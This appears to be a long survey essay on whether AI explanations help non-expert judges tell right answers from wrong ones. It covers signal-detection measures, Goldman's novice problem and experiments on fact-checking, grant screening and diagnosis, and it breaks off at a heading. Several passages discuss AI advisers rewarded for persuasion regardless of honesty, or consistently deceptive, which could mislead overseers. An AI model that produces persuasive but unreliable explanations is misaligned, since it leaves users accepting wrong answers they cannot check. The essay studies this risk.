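# When AI explanations inform human judges who cannot verify them

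## What does it mean for an explanation to inform a judge who cannot check it?

People consult AI systems about law, medicine, money and other subjects they do not know well, and the answers usually come with reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, with most of their messages asking for information or practical guidance. The reasons an AI gives may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or may just make any answer easier to accept.

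Suppose someone without legal training must choose between two answers to a question about the law of evidence. An AI system recommends one and defends it in a few confident paragraphs, giving a rule, an exception, and a reason why the exception does not apply. She understands every sentence, but she does not know whether the rule exists in that form, and she cannot find out by rereading the explanation.

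Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people in roughly this position. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (a constructed language). They answered first alone and then again after a free conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Alone, the participants got 55 percent right, a little better than guessing. After the conversation they got 71 percent. They would have got 75 percent by taking the model's direct answer every time.

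Psychologists who study advice call the person making the decision the judge and the source of the recommendation the adviser. The adviser may be an AI system or another person. An explanation is the reasons the adviser gives for an answer, whether or not those reasons produced it. Judges verify an answer when they establish, through their own check, whether the answer or a step it depends on is right. The person in the legal example cannot verify the answer, but she may be able to verify part of the explanation. One theory holds that explanations help only to the extent that they allow such verification.

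Overreliance, in the narrow sense, means accepting an adviser's answer when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the word more broadly for any reliance beyond what a system's abilities warrant. Overreliance in the narrow sense is easier to count, but a judge who always follows an adviser that is right 95 times in 100 will overrely five times, even though she may have no better policy. Her results therefore need to be compared with the deference baseline, the accuracy she would reach by always accepting the adviser's answer. Recchia's participants scored below their deference baseline of 75 percent.

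Experimenters set the baseline when they decide how often the adviser will be wrong. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns, and that answer is usually wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that this even split lets an experimenter study right and wrong advice with equal statistical power. It also makes deference useless, because a judge who always agreed with the adviser would score 50 percent. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to support, which is closer to ordinary use of an AI system. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner.

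### Telling answers apart, and accepting more of them

An explanation can improve the judge's discrimination, meaning the gap between how often she accepts right answers and how often she accepts wrong ones. It can also produce an acceptance shift, a general rise or fall in her willingness to accept answers, whether right or wrong. An explanation is informative only if it improves discrimination. Accuracy does not separate the two effects, because either can change it.

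Suppose an adviser answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right, so a judge who accepted every answer would score 70. Without explanations, the judge accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones. When she rejects an answer she takes the other option, so she scores a point for each right answer she accepts (56) and each wrong one she rejects (15), for a total of 71. When the adviser adds explanations, she accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 75 percent of the wrong ones. She gains 7 points on the right answers and loses 7.5 on the wrong ones, which lowers her score to 70.5.

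The judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but with the explanations the gap has fallen from 30 percentage points to 15, and she now accepts three out of four wrong answers. An experimenter who looked only at the score would miss this and conclude that the explanations had made no difference.

Suppose next that the share of right answers changes and her acceptance rates stay as they were. If *p* is that share, *H* the rate at which she accepts right answers and *F* the rate at which she accepts wrong ones, her accuracy is

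*pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*),

which gives the following scores out of 100.

| Adviser's right answers | Judge without explanations | Judge with explanations | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 50 |
| 70 | 71 | 70.5 | 70 |
| 90 | 77 | 83.5 | 90 |

With an adviser that is right half the time, the explanations do obvious damage, although the judge still beats deference comfortably. With an adviser that is right nine times in ten they look like a success, and she would have done better to agree to everything. Her acceptance rates are the same in every row. Raw accuracies from experiments with different shares of wrong advice are therefore not comparable, and neither are claims that explanations "helped" or "hurt" when they rest on accuracy alone. A reader needs the two acceptance rates and the share of right advice. (Real judges may change their rates when the advice gets worse.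 Whether they do so is something to find out by experiment.)

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a standard way to pull the two effects apart. It supposes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of how convincing it is, that right answers on average leave a stronger impression, and that she accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. If the impressions left by right and by wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d-prime (*d′*). The criterion (*c*) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. In symbols,

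*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.80 becomes 0.84. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A negative *c* means that she leans towards acceptance, a positive one that she leans towards rejection.

In the example, *d′* falls from 0.84 to 0.61 and *c* moves from −0.42 to −0.98, so the judge has become more lenient and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a pure acceptance shift, *d′* would stay at 0.84, and if she accepted 90 percent of right answers she would also accept about 67 percent of wrong ones. Her score with the adviser who is right 70 percent of the time would then rise from 71 to about 73 percent, even though she was no better at telling right from wrong. A gain in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that an explanation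 informed the judge.

Leniency can still be good policy when the AI is more accurate than the person it advises. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out that a person should accept more of the AI's advice in that case, and that a neutral criterion serves her best when the two are about equally accurate. They then measured discrimination (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) in ten datasets from experiments of 2019 to 2024, with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled figures correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked reluctance to take advice. On the hotel reviews, people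 alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so people would have gained from accepting more of its answers even without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Four of the datasets also had conditions with explanations, sixteen in total, which showed no clear pattern in either measure.

People who know little about a subject have less of a first opinion to defend, and they may lean towards the model's answer instead. In Recchia's experiment, the conversation raised the odds that participants gave to the model's answer by an average factor of about 4.5 when that answer was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. So the conversations gave participants some information, but also moved them towards the model's answer whether or not it was right.

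When the judges are AI models, experimenters can hold everything fixed except the explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models a picture, a question about it and a candidate answer, and asked each model whether the answer was correct. Adding a plain justification raised average acceptance of right answers from about 77 to 87 percent, and of wrong answers from about 58 to 70 percent. The criterion moved by 0.39 towards acceptance, and the average change in *d′* was too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy fell by less than two points, and for one model, Google's Gemma 3-27B, it rose even though the model rejected fewer wrong answers. Generic filler unrelated to the question shifted the criterion slightly towards rejection, which suggests that the effect depends on support for the particular answer and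 not merely on extra text. Because the judges were models and could see the picture themselves, the experiment illustrates the measures better than it predicts what people will do.

### The novice and the experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the question its modern form in *Experts* (2001), where a novice must decide which of two people who claim expertise to believe when they contradict each other. She has no opinions of her own in the field, or does not trust the ones she has, and must decide while remaining a novice. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman thought she could sometimes have good reasons for it.

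Goldman found that experts' arguments, taken at face value, give a novice few grounds for trusting one expert over another. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot establish its truth from what she knows, and exoteric if she may be able to. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and the novice is also badly placed to judge whether the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion. She therefore mostly lacks direct justification, which requires grounds for believing both the premises and the step from them to the conclusion. She can still have indirect justification, by inferring how much an expert knows from how the expert argues. If one expert answers every objection with a rebuttal and the other never manages to, she has some reason to think the first knows more, even though she cannot judge whether any single rebuttal is sound. Goldman also gives some weight to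 quick, smooth replies, but much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Smoothness is very weak evidence of knowledge in an AI adviser that replies smoothly on any subject, whether or not it is right.

Goldman lists four sources of evidence a novice can use besides the argument itself: agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. On interests, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

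Goldman is wary of judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. He measures the weight of one expert's belief as the probability that the expert would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would believe it if it were false. A second expert who agrees multiplies that ratio by another, the probability of agreeing with the first if the claim is true divided by the probability of agreeing if it is false. If the second expert would follow the first just as readily either way, the second ratio is 1, and a thousand such followers add no evidence. The same reasoning applies to explanations, although Goldman does not extend it to them. To a judge who cannot verify it, a convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if the adviser would have been less likely to produce an equally convincing one for a wrong answer.

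Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, but scoring the expert's past answers seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks. He responds that a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can check it, and exoteric at another, when novices can check it too. In 2000, only specialists could say whether an eclipse would be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A novice who checks such predictions when the time comes can find out who has the knowledge without learning any astronomy. Often, though, the novice has no such record to consult, and a juror cannot compile one for the witnesses in a trial. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

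Goldman's novice cannot change her experts' incentives. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), asked what a novice could achieve if she controlled the experts' rewards. His early proposal, from a blog on AI control, is preserved on Arbital as *Human arguments and AI control*. In it, he considered defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems would supply the explanations and be rewarded in training for making them compelling, whether or not they were honest. This definition works only if people can reliably tell good actions from bad ones using explanations meant to persuade them.

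Christiano suggested trying this first with people as both the experts and the judge. The experiment needs a few experts, a judge who does not understand their field, and a hard question. For instance, finance professionals might advise a consumer choosing a product, or physicists might advise an undergraduate who must predict the result of a new experiment. The experts care about neither the judge nor the truth. The judge has little time and wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they did care. She can influence them only through what she rewards. She might ask one expert for a recommendation, have a second argue against it, and pay whichever persuades her more. Christiano had in mind sessions of two to eight hours, with play money if necessary, and the same experts returning to face new judges so they could learn which tactics work. The experimenter would then compare the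 judge's answers with those the experts would have given, or with the truth where someone knows it.

He also listed reasons why a good result might not carry over to AI. An AI system may be less able than a human expert to explain itself, and may exceed its users by more than an expert exceeds a layperson. It will also probably think in less familiar ways, which worried him more than the size of the gap. Human experts may follow the norms of civil argument even when breaking them would help their case, or may be bad at deception, so a judge may find them easier to handle than a capable AI adviser.

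## Do explanations from an honest but fallible AI improve people's decisions?

Most experiments on AI advice use a system that tries to give the right answer and sometimes fails, which is easier to deal with than Christiano's indifferent experts. To measure the effect of the system's explanations, an experimenter needs three groups of judges: one that decides alone, one that sees only the AI's recommendation, and one that sees the same recommendation with an explanation. Comparing only the first and third groups would not show whether an improvement came from the explanation or the recommendation.

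### Early comparisons

The influential paper *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenged the idea that explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved decisions, but only on tasks where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the person working with it. On such tasks, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on two tasks about the tone of reviews and one from the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, so they beat the deference baseline. Explanations did not add to the gain. They caused an acceptance shift, making people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

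In the same year, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran the three-group comparison with 300 people recruited online (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). Half of them used short profiles of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years, and the other half used census profiles to predict who had a high income. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanation was an if-then rule listing the features in a profile that were enough to determine the AI's prediction.

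On the census task, where the AI was right about 84 percent of the time, participants did better with a recommendation than without one, and adding the rule made no reliable difference. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69 percent of the time, people scored 64 percent alone, and neither the recommendation by itself nor the recommendation with the rule reliably improved on that. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The rule did not measurably change that ability or make them more likely to follow the AI. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI advice scored higher than the AI, and four of those 14 had seen explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the recommendation-only condition, they could easily have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

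They also cite two earlier experiments in which explanations improved on a bare recommendation, one about the fat content of pictured food and the other about fake hotel reviews, and suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive. Bansal's objection could also explain the hotel review result. The AI was far more accurate than people at that task, so a greater willingness to accept its answers would have been enough to raise people's scores.

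*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Recchia and colleagues summarise its findings. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, although this loss disappeared when the analysis was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, it usually did worse than the AI alone, so people fell below their deference baseline. The AI is more likely to be the more accurate of the two when the judge lacks the knowledge to settle the question.

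### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Explanations in the early experiments were often short rules or highlighted words. Language models can write a fluent paragraph for any answer, and *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how such paragraphs affect people checking facts. The study gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half true and half false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. A typical claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

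The 80 participants formed five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant. The third saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT, which had been given the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it.

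Participants judged 59 percent of claims correctly without help, 73 percent with the Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74 percent with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78 percent of the time, so on average neither group did as well as it would have by always accepting them.

The two kinds of help look similar overall but differ when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The table below converts the accuracies that Si and colleagues report into rates of agreement with that verdict. Three of the groups never saw the verdict, so their figures show how often they happened to reach the same answer.

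| What participants saw | Agreement with right verdicts | Agreement with wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

People who read the explanation accepted nearly two thirds of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. They did about as well overall as people who read the paragraphs because most of the verdicts were right. If ChatGPT had been right only half the time and these rates had stayed the same, readers of the explanation would have scored 61 percent and readers of the paragraphs 66 or 67 percent. With 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. No group saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so the experiment does not show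 how much of the agreement came from the reasons.

In their comments, many participants said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the source, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong verdict most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about where a man died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Participants could notice this without knowing anything about the man, but checking for contradictions fails when a wrong explanation is consistent.

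Showing explanations for both answers reduced overreliance, but people then accepted fewer correct verdicts too. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which made the choice easy. In about a quarter of the comments from this group, participants said that both explanations supported the same answer, and they chose that answer. When ChatGPT did argue for a false claim, the error could be hard to catch. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. One explanation repeated this as fact and the other correctly put him fifth, but readers could not tell from the two texts which was right.

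### Questioning the model, and searching the web

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people question an unreliable language model, which readers of a fixed explanation cannot do. Scalable oversight research looks for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Participants talked with the model before answering multiple-choice questions, some testing factual knowledge in many subjects and others about long stories they did not have time to read in full. On both kinds of question, people with the model did better than people alone and better than the model alone, so they beat the deference baseline. Bowman and colleagues suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

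Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and reached a less encouraging interpretation. On the factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong answer. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern, which is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and following the model on the rest.

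Suppose someone knows the answers to 50 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the others, which gives her 62 or 63 right. The model is right on 65 percent of the questions, and is just as accurate on those she knows as on those she doesn't. If she answers the 50 she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she gets 82 or 83 right, well above either score, without assessing any arguments. But if the model's 65 right answers include all 50 that she knows, the same strategy gives her 65, the same as accepting all the model's answers. Her advantage depends on knowing the answers to questions the model gets wrong, and a more capable model gets fewer wrong.

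The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy. Participants may have talked longer about harder questions, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if the questioning helped. The pattern also did not appear on the questions about stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own but still did better with the model than the model did alone. Recchia's reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence that questioning works on factual questions and leaves the result on stories largely unexplained.

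Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment, which used GPT-3.5, so that participants' prior knowledge would help little. Participants fell short of the 75 percent deference baseline. The researchers had told them about tactics that had seemed useful in Bowman's experiment, such as asking about specific facts, or resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model would contradict itself.

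The model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still ended with the right answer. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to follow it. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's responses to different questions. The rest included lucky guesses and a few slips in entering the answer. Questioning could therefore expose errors, but mostly because the model was inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model that is consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

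Half of the participants in the experiment also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The arguments made them more cautious. By the end, they had multiplied the odds they gave to the model's direct answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall, they scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the planned test found no reliable advantage. The group without the arguments scored clearly below the deference baseline, while the group with them scored below it by a margin small enough that it could be chance.

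The second experiment gave judges more time, better pay and access to evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork and asked each 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of the questions, and gave new probabilities. After searching the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

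Participants got 74 percent right without the research questions and 73 percent with them, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. On average, searching the web raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant, who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

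Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if a person would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. This is hard to do in 20 minutes on an unfamiliar point of law. GPT-4's research questions did little to help, and experts judged only 39 percent of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't. The difference disappeared among the 39 participants in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer and could decide when to stop.

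Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, so the AI's advice did not measurably improve on searching alone. Their scores varied much more than those of participants with AI advice. Two got about 90 and 88 percent right, higher than anyone with AI advice, and two others got 50 and 58 percent. Participants with AI advice mostly scored within a few points of the AI's 75 percent, as they would if nearly all of them had followed it on most questions. Because the unaided group had only ten people, this pattern is tentative and worth testing again.

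### Grant screening and skin lesions

The experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used versions from 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. People who always deferred to a newer model would therefore be right more often, but that does not settle what explanations do when a model is wrong. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs challenges for projects with a social purpose. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated real submissions alone, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written explanation. The experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no group that saw only the recommendation.

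In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that bare recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions, while recommendations with explanations did not, although evaluators followed them more often. The extra compliance was greatest when the model recommended rejection, so evaluators turned down more submissions that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. Rejecting a good submission is the worse mistake in a first screening, because later judges can still stop a weak submission but will never see one that has been rejected. The researchers attribute the result to a loss of "productive overrides", cases in which an evaluator correctly goes against the model. In their words, the explanations work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

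A good decision here means one that agrees with the panel, whose members may also misjudge an early project. But this limitation applies equally to all three groups, so it does not explain why the written reasons removed the benefit of the recommendation. Wright does not report how often the model agreed with the panel, so we cannot tell whether evaluators would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

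Medical diagnosis offers a firmer standard of correctness. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues had 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Participants might see an AI diagnosis alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with pictures of similar cases.

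According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right, more than a bare diagnosis or pictures did. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for a bare diagnosis. If these figures are percentage points relative to no AI help, an AI with written explanations would improve laypeople's accuracy overall if it were right more than about 61 percent of the time. Even above that threshold, the AI's errors could reduce accuracy more with explanations than without them.

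Explanations often made laypeople more confident, whether or not the AI was right, and many were convinced even by explanations that the researchers had deliberately made poor. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) also reports that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing, and that they relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own opinion. This suggests asking users for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's, though a layperson's own diagnosis may do little to help her judge the explanation.

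Physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percent with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 percent with the explanation, a difference that may be due to chance. The explanation did improve the match between their confidence and their accuracy, as DHInsights reports. This could be useful in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can order a test or ask a colleague, but it would not show up in an experiment that counted only right answers. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the influence of the explanations falls sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

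These changes in accuracy do not show whether either group beat the deference baseline. Deference would probably have worked better on some images than on others. HospiMedica reports that the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant objects. A judge who could recognise the second kind of image would have good reason to override the AI on it, with or without an explanation.

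### Explanations that helped

Radiologists did diagnose more accurately in one experiment when a language model gave its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, asked radiologists to diagnose real patients from images such as CT and MRI scans. There were 101 participants, according to *Medical diagnoses: how AI explanations help doctors*, a release from the University of Munich (LMU). The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw the model's diagnosis alone, a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

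The radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning did best. Spitzer and colleagues report that their accuracy was 7.2 percent higher than with the diagnosis alone, which is only just statistically significant (P = 0.040), and 9.7 percent higher than with the differential diagnosis (P = 0.004). The improvement does not seem to come from following the AI's advice more often. The trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes this group's reliance on the AI as more appropriate, whereas the differential diagnosis made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors are familiar with differential diagnoses, so familiarity was evidently not what made an explanation useful.

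The researchers conclude that reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The radiologists had the scans and the training to check each step against them, whereas Recchia's participants had no comparable way to check what they read about the law of evidence. However, these comparisons are all between groups of radiologists, so they don't show whether any group did better than the model alone.

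Explanations can also help a judge who has information that the AI lacks. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. In a secondary experiment, explanations improved their decisions by complementing their private information. An explanation can do this by showing whether the AI's prediction already reflects what the lender knows. She should adjust the prediction only if it does not, because otherwise she would count the same fact twice.

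Chan's participants nevertheless undervalued these explanations. To value an explanation correctly, a lender must think ahead about what it might reveal and how she would decide in each case, and participants failed to do this. In the main experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. They avoided these explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

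## How much depends on whether the judge can check part of the explanation?

The radiologists who gained from a model's step-by-step reasoning could compare each step with the scan. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer, or at least make verifying it easier, if it is to help them make better individual decisions than they or the AI would make alone.

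Suppose someone asks an AI system where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. If the reader trusts the encyclopedia, they can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to find this out, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format does not determine whether a reader can check the answer.

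Even the Einstein example depends on trusting the source. The person asking about the law of evidence could use a quoted statute in the same way, but she would need to confirm that the quotation was genuine and that no other provision changed its effect.

Researchers have often tried to make explanations faithful, meaning that they describe how the model really reached its answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful but useless to almost everyone. Anyone who can follow a proof can use it to check the AI's answer, even if the proof is unfaithful because the AI composed it afterward.

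An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10 percent of the time but whose explanation always lets people tell whether its answer is right. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone would accept the correct answers and work out the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 percent. Someone who is right half the time alone would reach 55 percent. Always deferring to the AI would give 10 percent.

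To test their theory against published results, Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental comparisons by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where the explanations did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons themselves after the results were public. In addition, one of the five successes was Bowman's experiment with long stories, and it is still unclear why people succeeded there.

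### What an ideal judge would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve a decision. They start with an ideal agent who sees all the details of a case, knows how often cases with those details turn out each way, and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. If *R*(*V*) is this agent's average payoff with information *V*, the value of that information is

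*R*(*V*) − *R*(∅),

where ∅ means knowing only how common each outcome is overall. Let *X* be the details of the case, *Ŷ* the AI's prediction, and *Z* an explanation that a program computes from *X* and *Ŷ*. Guo and colleagues prove that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent because it only restates or rearranges information the agent already has. For the same reason, the prediction adds nothing if the agent already sees everything that went into it.

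One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Her payoff is 1 if she orders it for a patient with the disease, 0 if she orders it for a healthy patient, and a value in between, here 0.5, if she does not order it. She should order it only if the probability of disease is above one half. Suppose scans indicate an 80 percent chance of disease for half of all patients and a 20 percent chance for the other half. Without the scans, the best average payoff is 0.5. An ideal doctor who sees them orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and averages 0.65. Highlighting parts of the scan would not change the probabilities or her payoff.

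A real doctor may misread scans. If she puts 70 percent of patients in the right risk group, her average payoff is 0.56. If highlighting the relevant area helps her put 90 percent in the right group, her average payoff rises to 0.62. The highlighting helps her use the scan better but adds no information to it, so her average payoff cannot exceed 0.65, however good the highlighting is.

Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of people who fall short of an ideal decision-maker. Some take in the details of a case imperfectly. Others have accurate beliefs but choose badly because they lack time or attention. An explanation could help both. But some people know nothing about how the details of a case, or the AI's predictions, relate to the truth, so they have no basis for assessing either. An explanation can help them only if it directly includes information about the answer, such as the probability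 that the AI is right.

Like the layperson with the legal question, that person could learn a rule from an AI's explanation, whereas the ideal agent would already know how such cases turn out. Explanations can therefore help real people without contradicting the theorem, which shows that when an explanation only reworks information already in the case, any benefit must come from the limits of the person using it. The theorem does not apply to an explanation that adds new evidence, such as a test result missing from the patient's file.

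Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a task they do poorly alone. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with which words the AI used. In the other, Bansal's experiment on the tone of reviews, explanations changed accuracy by no more than about two points. They held little useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that a trial run without explanations could have predicted this.

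*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to design explanations that highlight information people are not already using. In an online experiment, adding these to a standard explanation reduced people's errors more than the standard explanation alone did.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must help people verify the answer. They argue that an explanation can also help people make better use of what they know. For example, a doctor who learns that an AI has low overall accuracy could rely more on her own examination, even though this information doesn't verify any of the AI's answers. This objection is weaker when the judge has little knowledge of her own.

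People can also make worse decisions if they mistake repeated information for new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent of her own information even when both rest on the same facts. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient is ill, and a test raises them to 3 to 1. The AI reaches the same odds from the same test. If she counts its advice as a second piece of evidence, she arrives at 9 to 1. In the model, this mistake can make an informative AI worse than no AI. An explanation that named the test could prevent the mistake, as with Chan's lenders, although Amin and colleagues study only recommendations.

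### Effort and knowledge

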